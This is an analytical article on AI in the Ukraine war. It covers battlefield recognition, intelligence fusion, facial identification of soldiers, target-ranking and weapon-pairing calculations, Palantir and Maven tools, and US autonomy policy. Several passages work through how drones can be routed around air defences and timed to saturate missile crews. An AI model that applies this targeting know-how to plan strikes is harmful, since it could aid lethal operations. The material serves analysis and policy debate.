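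Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the camera images that recognition models work from. CSIS reports that recognition software on board drones has a range of up to two kilometres in the best conditions and about one kilometre on average in combat. The ministry says that further training improves detection of tanks hidden in forests, but it gives no separate rate for those tanks or for bad weather.

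In 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly about 84% of the time, against about 60% for the Pentagon's Maven software, which fell below 30% in snow. Maven's developers have had more than two years to improve it since then, but the drop in snow shows why a single average accuracy rate is a poor guide to how such software will perform in a Ukrainian winter.

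People are harder to classify than vehicles, and mistakes about them are more dangerous. In 2025 Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the officers Bondar interviewed concluded that false positives were still too common to leave the decision to a machine. In June 2026 Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, still favoured having software recommend and a person decide. He also said in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that his staff were still working out with army units how to measure what AI adds across the whole targeting cycle.

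### Movement patterns instead of single vehicles

Avengers draws boxes around vehicles, but the bird-migration model that NATO's Allied Command Transformation has adapted for Delta analyses activity at scale rather than tracking individuals, according to its creator, Talia Beech. The model should eventually show users where Russian activity is dense and which way it is moving. For example, a brigade could learn that movement is increasing behind one village, even though no single lorry there looks important.

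The main difficulty is that the number of sightings depends on how much anyone was looking, as well as on what was there. Ecologists know this problem well, since ten sightings in one valley and two in the next may mean that the first valley has more birds, or only more birdwatchers. At the front, a drop in sightings could mean that troops have left or that fog has grounded the drones, so a model has to correct for the amount of observation.

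NATO and Ukraine's joint training and analysis centre is helping to build the model into Delta. NATO's Allied Command Transformation presents the project partly as a signal to Russian forces that they can be watched from far away. Its announcement gives no accuracy figures, and the command's wish to impress an opponent gives it a reason to sound confident before the tool is in use.

### Radio traffic, reports and engine noise

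Russian troops often talked over unencrypted radio in the first weeks of the invasion, and anybody with a receiver could record them. WIRED's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter* (2022) reported that Primer, an American company, had built software that captured, transcribed and translated such conversations and picked out the useful parts. In one exchange, a soldier asks where the artillery is and what it is firing, then repeatedly demands that "Yug 95" name his map square. WIRED could not establish whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the same conversation.

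Even a perfect transcript of that exchange shows only a call sign and a worried unit, with no location. To locate the unit, an analyst needs a bearing on the transmitter or an earlier message in which the unit gave its position under the same call sign. Small transcription errors can also misplace a target. In a six-figure grid reference, a mistake in the last digit moves the target at least 100 metres, and a mistake in the first moves it at least ten kilometres.

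Griselda, a Ukrainian system, handles intercepted speech and the written messages that soldiers and civilians send. After transcription, it extracts names, places and equipment and links them in a network, so that an analyst can find every message that mentions a certain call sign or village. Its co-founder Oleksiy Teplukhin told CSIS that this cuts human labour by about 99%. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) points out that the figure is the maker's own. Teplukhin was comparing the system with rooms full of people typing out recordings, so the figure concerns clerical work and does not show how often the software transcribes speech incorrectly.

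The system began in March 2022 as a Telegram bot for civilian reports. Its other founder, Dmytro Shamrai, told Lebedeva (2024), in *Turns chaotic data into goals for the Armed Forces*, that from the start witnesses made mistakes and Russians sent false reports to draw Ukrainian fire onto civilian sites. In his example, someone reports that Russian soldiers are sleeping in a village cultural centre. Griselda gathers what else is known about the place from satellite images, aerial reconnaissance, radio intelligence and hacked databases, and checks whether Russians were there before. An operator then decides whether the evidence is good enough to pass on, and the army decides what to do.

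Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. Suppose two villagers are each wrong three times in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 9% of cases, but if the second only repeats what the first told him, both are wrong in 30% of cases, even though the report now looks confirmed. Griselda's team had a similar problem after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023, when fifty messages might ask for the rescue of one person who had already left the roof.

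Shamrai put Griselda's output in 2023 at about 4,000 targets a week. With two operators on shift around the clock, that is one target every five minutes per operator, not counting the reports they rejected. He says a decision often takes seconds and a new operator needs only a few hours' training. Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence* cites 28 seconds for an item to pass through the system and four levels of verification. Neither source gives the share of targets that turned out to be there, which is the figure that matters most to a gunner.

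Zvook is a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. Its software distinguishes their engine noise from the sounds of birds and cars, and a detection usually appears in Delta within 12 seconds. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% but does not explain what it is a percentage of. If 1.6% of alerts are false, the system is very good. If 1.6% of harmless sounds trigger an alert, a station that hears 1,000 such sounds and five drones in one night would raise about 16 false alerts and at most five real ones. When Russia introduces a new drone, the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train the software to recognise it.

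### Searching for a face

Clearview AI, an American company, runs a search engine for faces. Its software turns a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, compares it with lists made from pictures on the public web, and returns the closest matches with links to their pages. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told The Record that he thought of offering the software to Ukraine when he saw photographs of captured Russian soldiers. Clearview gave Ukraine free access. At the time, its database held about 20 billion faces, including many from the Russian social network VKontakte, according to a New York Times report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

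Within a month, five Ukrainian agencies had run more than 5,000 searches, identifying dead soldiers and prisoners and checking travellers against their identity papers. TIME's *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* reports that by late 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using the tool and had identified more than 230,000 Russians. Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals* reports that the border guard service has separately claimed more than 10,000 identifications, including people who took children to Russia. These totals describe the early years of the war, so they are poor evidence of how much Ukraine uses the tool in late 2026, and none includes a count of wrong matches.

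Critics have warned about misidentification since the beginning, and the size of the database is a strong reason for concern. Suppose the software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. Checking a traveller against his passport photograph takes one comparison, so an error is very unlikely. Searching 20 billion faces for an unknown man would produce about 20,000 lookalikes, from which the software shows the closest. If the database has no picture of him, all the faces shown belong to other people.

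Research for the US Department of Energy found that decomposition makes facial recognition less effective, although a 2021 conference paper had more promising results, according to Screenshot Media's *Ukraine begins using Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology against Russia*. Tymchenko, an official in Kyiv who used the software, told TIME that it often identified dead men with closed eyes or partly burned faces. He judged matches by whether they looked right, but a convincing lookalike would also pass that test. Documents on the body or a relative's confirmation would be a better test.

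Ukraine used some of these matches to write to the families of the dead. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said in March 2022 that the aim was to let relatives collect the bodies and that many did. Reuters could not confirm this (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*). By April, Ukraine had scanned more than 8,600 faces and contacted 582 families, some of whom received a picture of the body (IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022)). Supporters could argue that Russia was hiding its losses and that families had a right to know. Some military analysts feared that the messages would harden Russian support for the war. If a match was wrong, Ukraine would be telling parents that a living son was dead, and they would have little reason to believe its later messages.

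## Choosing what to strike and with what

After an operator has confirmed a howitzer and marked it on the shared map, an officer still has to decide whether to strike it, with which weapon and when. Decision support is software that ranks, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decision. In targeting, it ranks the known targets, pairs them with weapons, and plans routes and timing. An officer can work this out on paper for two targets, but a staff has good reason to use software when it has two hundred and the available guns and drones change every few minutes.

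### Ranking the targets

Ranking targets begins with scoring how much the loss of each would hurt the enemy. The score depends on the situation, since a howitzer shelling a trench matters more than the same howitzer on its way to a workshop. Ukraine already scores targets by awarding its drone units points for verified kills, and Delta's Mission Control module feeds into the scheme, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*. With a points table, every crew knows in advance what headquarters wants, but the table cannot reflect the needs of each sector. A brigade about to lose a river crossing may care more about destroying a lorry carrying bridging equipment than a tank that earns more points.

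Ranking by value alone also goes wrong when targets move. Suppose a battery needs ten minutes for each target, a howitzer worth 10 is dug in for the night, and a lorry worth 6 will leave in fifteen minutes. The battery can attack both if it starts with the lorry, but if it starts with the howitzer, the lorry will leave before the second attack ends. A good ranking must therefore account for how long each target will stay, which is harder to estimate than its value.

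A targeting program is safer if it rules out unlawful targets before scoring the rest. If it only subtracted points for a hospital next to the lorry, a valuable enough target could outweigh the penalty. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes exercises in which American staff filter the candidates down to lawful targets before prioritising them.

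### Pairing targets with weapons

Suppose an officer has one artillery battery and one attack drone, each able to attack once, and two targets, a howitzer worth 10 and a truck worth 6. The artillery destroys the howitzer with probability 0.6 and the truck with probability 0.5. The drone destroys the howitzer with probability 0.5 and the truck with probability 0.1, perhaps because the truck is under anti-drone netting that shells pass through.

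The expected value of an attack is the target's worth multiplied by the probability of destroying it. Suppose a howitzer is worth 10 and a truck 6, and the weapons available are artillery and a drone. Sending the drone to the howitzer and the artillery to the truck gives 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 8.0. Many people would instead start with the most valuable target and give it the best weapon, which sends the artillery to the howitzer and the drone to the truck, for 10 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.1 = 6.6. The first pairing is better because the artillery is only slightly more likely than the drone to destroy the howitzer, but five times as likely to destroy the truck.

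| Artillery fires at | Drone attacks | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzer | Truck | 6.0 + 0.6 = 6.6 |
| Truck | Howitzer | 3.0 + 5.0 = 8.0 |
| Howitzer | Howitzer | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 |
| Truck | Truck | 6 × 0.55 = 3.3 |

Sending both weapons at the howitzer also yields 8.0. If the misses are independent, both weapons miss with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the howitzer is destroyed with probability 0.8. The tie depends on the truck being worth exactly 6. If it is worth 7, splitting the weapons yields 8.5, which is better than 8.0, and if it is worth 5, splitting yields only 7.5. If an officer is unsure whether the truck is worth 5 or 7, more precise calculation cannot make the program's answer reliable.

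The best pairing depends on the probabilities as well as the values. The reverse pairing beats the first one only while the drone's chance against the howitzer is above 0.36. If a new Russian jammer cuts that chance to 0.3, the reverse pairing yields 6.0, and the officer should go back to using artillery on the howitzer. A program that still uses the old figure will recommend the wrong plan.

None of this requires a trained model. Ten weapons and ten targets can be paired one to one in 3,628,800 ways, but a textbook method finds the best pairing almost at once. The problem is much harder when several weapons may attack one target, and programs for large cases often return a good answer that may not be the best. Machine learning could help with the inputs, for example by estimating from thousands of past strikes how often a given drone hits a howitzer under netting. The accuracy of that estimate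 would depend on whether crews recorded their misses as carefully as their hits.

### Planning routes and timing

A long-range drone must survive the flight before it can hit anything. Suppose the direct route to a refinery crosses three air-defence zones, and a drone survives each with probability 0.7. Its chance of passing all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. A detour that crosses only one zone raises that to 0.7, so about 70 of 100 drones arrive instead of 34. But the detour uses more fuel, which may put the refinery out of range or force the crew to fit a smaller warhead.

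Navigation programs find the shortest route by adding up the lengths of roads. Survival chances multiply, but their logarithms add, so the same kind of program can find the safest route if each zone's length is set to the negative logarithm of the chance of surviving it. In the example, each zone has a length of about 0.36, so the direct route totals 1.07 and the detour 0.36.

Timing matters because air-defence crews have a limited number of missiles ready. If twenty drones arrive together, a crew with eight missiles can stop at most eight, so at least twelve get past. If the same twenty arrive in four groups of five, with time to reload in between, the crew could in principle stop them all. For drones flying at 180 kilometres an hour from launch sites 900 and 600 kilometres away to arrive together, the nearer group has to take off an hour and forty minutes after the other.

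### Maven and the American headquarters in Wiesbaden

The best-documented software for these jobs is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs its functions from public demonstrations, a book by Katrina Manson, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. Project Maven began in 2017 to bring AI to American troops. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industrial partner. Officers use the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that receives detections from the wider project's recognition models.

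In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the models put a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite or drone picture. The user selects the target and sees which strike assets are nearby, and an algorithm can propose and rank them. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Part of the gain therefore comes from connecting the systems, as with Delta.

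The demonstrations show a user picking one target and then comparing weapons for it. If the software works as shown, this is the procedure that gave 6.6 in the example. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the algorithm would hold a weapon back for another target that needs it more, or how much weight it gives to time, distance and fuel. The descriptions are good evidence of what functions the program has, but little evidence of how good its recommendations are.

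Language models are a newer addition. Palantir's documents list tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for building assistants, and a 2023 company demonstration showed an analyst asking an assistant about a hypothetical battle and receiving proposed courses of action. An anonymous official of the US agency that analyses satellite images told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Even if both figures are right, they apply only to the steps that the software performs, so the whole targeting cycle speeds up by far less than fiftyfold.

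The most quoted figure for Maven comes from Probasco, who reports that in exercises the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. She interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system, and watched one development exercise. The comparison dates from 2024 and comes without an explanation of how performance was measured. The exercises also lacked enemy fire, and the count of 20 may leave out people elsewhere who prepare the data. The corps has clearly saved a great deal of clerical labour, but this does not show that it would achieve a hundredfold gain in a real war.

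Army leaders also hoped that the software would let firing units make a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If all twenty people did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to reject a burnt-out tank, but it is very little time to check whether anyone lives in the house next to a gun.

The same corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion. Adam Entous described what followed in a New York Times investigation, *The Partnership* (2025). From the spring of 2022, American and Ukrainian officers worked side by side at the US Army's European headquarters in Wiesbaden, Germany. Each morning they agreed on which Russian units and equipment mattered most. American and allied intelligence staff then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted communications for them, and gave the Ukrainians their coordinates.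 The Americans called these positions "points of interest" so that officials could truthfully deny passing on targets.

The Americans had the most control over HIMARS, the truck-mounted rocket launchers that Washington began supplying that summer. By Entous's account, American officers reviewed the Ukrainian target lists and advised on where to place the launchers and when to fire. Ukrainian crews were supposed to use only coordinates the Americans provided, and needed an electronic key card that the Americans could deactivate. This gave the Americans an effective veto over HIMARS strikes, though Ukrainian soldiers fired the rockets. In Maven's normal workflow, by contrast, a request to strike passes up a single American chain of command.

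Maven's share of this work is less clear. General Christopher Donahue, who set up the partnership in Wiesbaden, commanded the corps that was developing the system. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in April 2024 that the Americans had used Project Maven to help Ukraine, and that getting its data to soldiers in trenches had proved difficult. Neither he nor Entous says how many targets Maven's models found before an analyst did. The coordinates could have come from a model, an intercepted call, or an analyst who already knew where to look. Ukraine's rocket strikes in 2022 are therefore strong evidence that American intelligence was valuable, but only weak evidence that Maven's algorithms were.

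### Palantir's tools in Ukraine

Palantir also works directly with Kyiv. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited in June 2022, and a small team of local specialists in the capital adapts the software to front-line needs, according to The Insider. TIME reported in early 2024 that Ukrainian forces use it to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Information for a single operation may be spread across dozens of systems that cannot share it quickly, and commanders could wait hours or days for the full picture. Palantir's software combines satellite, drone and other surveillance data in one place.

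Palantir's Gotham, a platform for armies and intelligence agencies, also lets users direct sensors, for example by ordering a satellite picture of a particular place. An analyst might want to check a village where a radio intercept suggests that guns have arrived. If a satellite with an ordinary camera passes at 10:00 and one with radar at 11:30, the first is the better choice in clear weather, but only the radar will show anything under cloud. A program that has the orbits and the weather forecast can make that choice for hundreds of places at once. The new picture then goes to a recognition model, and the result appears beside the intercept. Palantir advertises the whole process as an "AI-powered kill chain", although matching orbits to places doesn't require AI.

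After meeting Karp in May 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, listed results that included a system for detailed analysis of Russian air strikes, AI for processing intelligence, and AI in the planning of deep strikes (LB.ua, *Ukraine and Palantir develop AI-powered system for detailed analysis*). The list shows what the ministry was using or wanted to be seen using, but it includes no measure of how well any of it works, and Fedorov was announcing further cooperation with the supplier at the time.

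The two sides also built Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By May, more than 100 companies were training over 80 models there to detect and intercept aerial targets. The ministry aims to identify every aerial target and intercept at least 95% of them, but LB.ua's article gives no current rates for comparison.

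On 31 May 2026, CNN broadcast the clearest public view of Palantir's software at work in Ukraine, a report from a unit of HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, that plans drone strikes deep inside Russia. The unit uses a Palantir platform called PRISMA. According to Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*, the footage showed live maps, flight paths and processed data on several screens while a commander with the call sign "Vector" planned operations. CNN also reported that PRISMA analyses where Russia intercepted earlier drones, which areas its radars cover and which routes previous waves flew. It uses this to look for gaps in the air defences and calculate other routes, including for drones already in the air. The monitoring centres are in several places so that the others can keep working if Russia hits one.

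The footage is good evidence that HUR has the software and uses it for long-range strikes, but it cannot show how the program chooses a route. The program could do everything CNN described using either a map of past losses and the ordinary route-finding method explained above, or a trained model that predicts where the next interception will happen. Which of the two Palantir chose is not public, and neither is the program's error rate.

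RBC-Ukraine's retelling, *Ukraine's intelligence uses Palantir AI to strike deep behind Russian lines* (2026), describes AI controlling thousands of drones at once, whereas Khomenko describes operators coordinating large numbers of them. RBC-Ukraine's version is hard to reconcile with the scale of the raids. The Russian defence ministry's count of drones shot down in November averages about 530 a day, and the ministry has no reason to undercount. Some drones got through and some nights are much busier than others, but thousands in the air at once would be exceptional. RBC-Ukraine also says such attacks are significantly more effective than conventional launches, but it gives no figure and does not compare raids planned with and without PRISMA.

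Planning from past interceptions also has a weakness, because losses reveal air defences only where drones have flown. Suppose Ukraine sent ten drones along one route and lost three, and sent a single drone along another and lost none. The second route has the better record, but if its defences stopped half of all drones, a lone drone would still get through half the time. Planners also cannot always tell whether a drone that stopped transmitting was shot down, was jammed or had engine trouble. Russian crews can move mobile launchers as well, so a route that is undefended one day may be defended two days later. A careful planner would send a few drones along uncertain routes to keep the map current, and accept that some will be lost.

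### Ukraine's own planning assistants

Since meeting Karp, Fedorov has lost his post as defence minister. Chiu's *Ukraine Cabinet Crisis Live* (2026) called his dismissal in July 2026 a surprise. Parliament appointed Yevhen Khmara as minister on 19 August with 312 votes, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine appoints new foreign, defense ministers* (2026). Khmara had been acting head of the Security Service of Ukraine and led its special operations centre. The ministry's AI projects have continued under Khmara, alongside the army's own.

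The army's Central Research Institute presented the army's own system, Marichka, on 22 July 2026 as a planning assistant for brigades, army corps and the larger groupings above them. The institute compares it to ChatGPT, but on closed military networks. According to РБК-Україна's *Українську ШІ-систему "Марічка" презентували для командирів ЗСУ* (2026), it is meant to gather and verify data, compare the strength of the two sides, estimate the resources and losses of a planned action, and model the situation on an interactive map. The commander makes the final decision.

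Military staffs have long compared strength by scoring each side's units and dividing one total by the other. Suppose a tank scores 10, an infantryman 1 and a drone crew 4. A Russian force of 10 tanks and 200 infantry then scores 300, and a Ukrainian force of 2 tanks, 100 infantry and 20 drone crews scores 200, which gives Russia an advantage of 1.5 to 1. If a drone crew scores 14 instead, the Ukrainian total rises to 400 and Ukraine has the advantage. In a war where drones cause most of the casualties, the result depends largely on the score for a drone crew. The institute has withheld Marichka's specifications on security grounds, so outsiders cannot check which scores it uses, or whether a language model or an ordinary formula does the calculation.

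Yurii Klyat, who heads the institute that built Marichka, says that commanders now need six to twelve hours and about 20 documents to reach a decision, and that the system will cut this to minutes. The six to twelve hours come from the army's planning norms, while the minutes are his forecast. Some of the work will also remain. If collecting documents and doing calculations takes four of six hours, and arguing about the plan and writing orders takes the other two, software that makes the first part instant still leaves two hours. An officer who skips the argument saves that time too, but accepts the program's plan largely unchanged.

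Marichka is still a pilot project. Твоє місто's *ШІ замість годин аналізу* (2026) reports that Marichka's developers built it on open information and test it only on training material, with no access to restricted documents. It has completed tasks on test data. The next stages are to secure its communication channels, then to load restricted and secret orders, and later to handle more highly classified material. Until then it cannot plan a real operation, because it has no access to real positions, orders and stocks.

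SPECTR, an assistant developed by the defence ministry's A1 centre, is further along. Several combat units were already testing it on 25 September 2026, according to a ministry statement in Pressorg24's *Будет прогнозировать действия противника* (2026). The ministry set up A1 in March with British support. SPECTR analyses combat data for patterns, recommends options for planning operations and automates routine staff work. It should run inside programs that the armed forces already use, and on local devices when the data is too sensitive to send elsewhere. Tsvyok, the centre's head, described it as in effect an operating system for waging war that would help choose effective courses of action and forecast the enemy's possible moves.

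In June Tsvyok predicted that the side whose system has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions will gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). Ukraine's archive of drone footage and strike records is unusual, but it records what Ukrainian crews looked at and chose to attack. A model trained on it may recommend drone strikes on roads because crews have mostly used drones there, even where shelling the tree line beside the road with artillery would do more damage.

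The ministry's statement includes no trial results, unit names or description of the models. Automating routine work is the easiest of SPECTR's functions to test, since a unit can time a daily report with and without it. Forecasting enemy moves is much harder to judge. If Russian troops attack a certain sector on 25 days out of 30, a forecast of "attack" every day is right 83% of the time but gives the brigade no new information. To be useful, SPECTR would have to beat that figure or warn of the five quiet days, using forecasts recorded in advance.

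## How decision support differs from autonomy in drones

Marichka, SPECTR and Maven leave the decision to strike to an officer, whereas some drones can finish an attack after their crew has lost contact with them. A planning program and a drone may use the same recognition model, so the technique does not distinguish decision support from autonomy. More useful distinctions are whether a person or a program does each step of the targeting cycle, where the program runs, and what happens when the radio link fails.

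### Four systems, step by step

| | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that selects its own target | Headquarters software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person | Person, sometimes with software alerts | Software, in an area a person chose | Software, and a person checks |
| Locate | Person | Person | Software | Software, and a person checks |
| Track | Person | Person, then software for the last stretch | Software | Software and person |
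| Choose target and weapon | Person | Person | Person chooses the drone, software the target | Software recommends, person decides |
| Strike | Pilot steers | Software steers at the end | Software steers | Crew of the weapon the officer picks |
| Assess | Person | Person, usually with a second drone | Nobody, unless a second drone is watching | Software and person |
| Where the targeting software runs | None needed | On the drone | On the drone | Servers or command-post computers |
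| If the link fails | Drone crashes or drifts | Attack continues if the drone has locked on | Search and attack continue | No strike, and the map goes out of date |

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that each hit by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies remotely using its camera feed, takes three to six people. Besides the pilot, someone watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer prepares the explosive charge, and a commander orders the attack. If jamming breaks the pilot's link to the drone, the whole team's work is wasted.

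A jammer's signal is strongest near the vehicle it protects, so a drone is most likely to lose its link to the pilot on the final approach. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target, such as a howitzer, while the video is still clear, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. If the link breaks before the pilot has marked a target, terminal guidance doesn't help.

The crew of a drone that selects its own target decides much less. The crew picks an area and a kind of target, such as lorries on a certain road, and launches the drone. Jamming the radio cannot stop the attack, but the crew also cannot call it off if a bus turns onto the road.

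Headquarters software runs far from the target on larger computers than a drone carries, so it can compare a video frame with a radio intercept from the day before. It cannot hit anything by itself, and if its link to the front fails, it stops receiving new reports and cannot get orders to crews. A wrong marker on a shared map can mislead many units, but someone may notice the error before anyone fires. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a howitzer makes only one wrong strike, but nobody can correct it in time, and every drone with the same model may make the same mistake.

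### The line in American policy

The US definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are precise enough to test on cases, and Bondar and Mande want to change them, though US policy binds neither army in Ukraine. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further input from its operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

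An operator who sends a drone against three tanks beside a bridge has selected the targets, because a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group. A model of tank does not, so an operator who sends a drone to attack any T-72 it finds has left the selection to the software. Semi-autonomous weapons may use software to find and track possible targets, point them out to an operator, time the shot or steer the final approach, as long as the operator decides what to engage. A drone that guides itself to a target after a pilot has locked onto it is therefore semi-autonomous.

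Under US policy, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles while people supervise them and can stop them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

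The Department of Defense's 2012 version also required semi-autonomous drones to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not pick targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 version covers this more generally by excluding from its exemptions any weapon with a mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone that starts choosing targets when jammed has such a mode, even if its crew normally flies it by hand.

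The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a rule that a human must be "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack, but that no such rule exists. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target before launch.

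This text is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum contains no new definition of an autonomous weapon, but it requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. This requirement is weaker than approval before each strike, since a person who watches the results and switches the system off after a mistake is also taking corrective action.

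NSPM-11 also directs the government to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system on which troops depend. This matters more for headquarters software than for a drone already in flight, because a supplier may host the software or update it remotely. The provision stems from a dispute that was already public. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against Anthropic, which refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

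A week after Trump signed, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter about the danger of a rushed rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In October a congressional watchdog reported that, according to officials, AI weapons projects do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

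### Is the command software a weapon?

Bondar and Mande want the rewritten directive to cover more than drones and missiles. They argue from the directive's own test, which concerns what the human does and doesn't mention the weapon's physical form. Command software can combine sensor reports, assign targets, and determine what to strike and when. If it does all this without a person, it selects and engages targets in the directive's sense, whichever weapon it uses. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can do so once activated, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

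A person still approves each strike. Delta shows a target and a crew decides whether to attack it, and Maven's workflow includes a human order. Bondar and Mande in effect acknowledge this when they write that the software will "soon" work without a human operator in the loop. Under their own definition, today's command software is not an autonomous weapon as long as the approval is real.

Their proposal would still make a difference, because the directive applies only to weapon systems, a term defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary. An official could argue that a targeting program on a server is just an office tool. If it counted as part of a weapon system, it would have to pass realistic tests against an enemy who tries to fool it, and operators would need a display that clearly shows what the software does and what they must do. These rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so they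 would help even when a person approves every strike.

Including the software would also prevent a settings change from creating an autonomous weapon without review. Suppose a program sends each recommended target to an officer, who clicks to send it to a drone crew. If the drones can take orders directly, a developer could remove the click in one update, and the same equipment would then select and engage targets on its own. A program with that option switched off should arguably face senior review before anyone can switch the option on.

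Bondar and Mande go too far when they add that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to destruction. That would arguably include a program that schedules ammunition lorries. Such a broad rule would group together systems that Wood and colleagues want regulators to treat separately, and it could slow the updates that made Delta useful. An autonomous weapon needs a new review when its algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval, which is a heavy burden for software that developers revise every few weeks.

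They also overstate what NSPM-11 says, citing it as placing accountability at every level of command when the obligations in that passage concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum's controllability requirement supports their argument better because it applies to AI systems in general.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a lighter update to the existing definitions. A modest change may well be enough for software that only makes recommendations, provided the Pentagon makes clear that such software can be part of a weapon system.

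### Three hundred approvals in a shift

An officer who receives 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, or 1 minute 48 seconds with an hour of breaks.

Suppose that 30 of the 300 recommendations are wrong, and that a careful check takes four minutes and catches four errors in five. If the officer had time to check everything, he would let six false targets through. In ten hours he can check only 150. He would miss about three errors among those, and if he approved the rest unchecked, he would let through about 15 more, for a total of 18. He could reject the unchecked half instead, but then he would lose about 135 real targets, and his superiors would probably notice that sooner than the mistakes.

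Formally, a person has selected all 300 targets. Whether that person's approval works as a safeguard depends on how much time and information they have, and on whether they can refuse without getting into trouble. An army can test this by adding known false targets to the list during an exercise. An officer who approves 15 out of 20 of them is a weak check on the software.

### Do people defer to the machine?

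Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Either error can be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification.

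Experiments on soldiers are rare, and earlier studies of military attitudes to AI mostly asked for opinions. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a task in which they could give in to bad advice. The researchers had invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course in May 2025, offering a tiny course bonus. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

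Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look and some features were partly or fully hidden. After they answered, a supposed teammate usually offered advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. In a control condition, the teammate could not be reached.

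In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation in 3.9% of rounds, against 9.0% for the public. These rates include rounds where the advice was right. A statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%). The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their rate is less certain than the public's.

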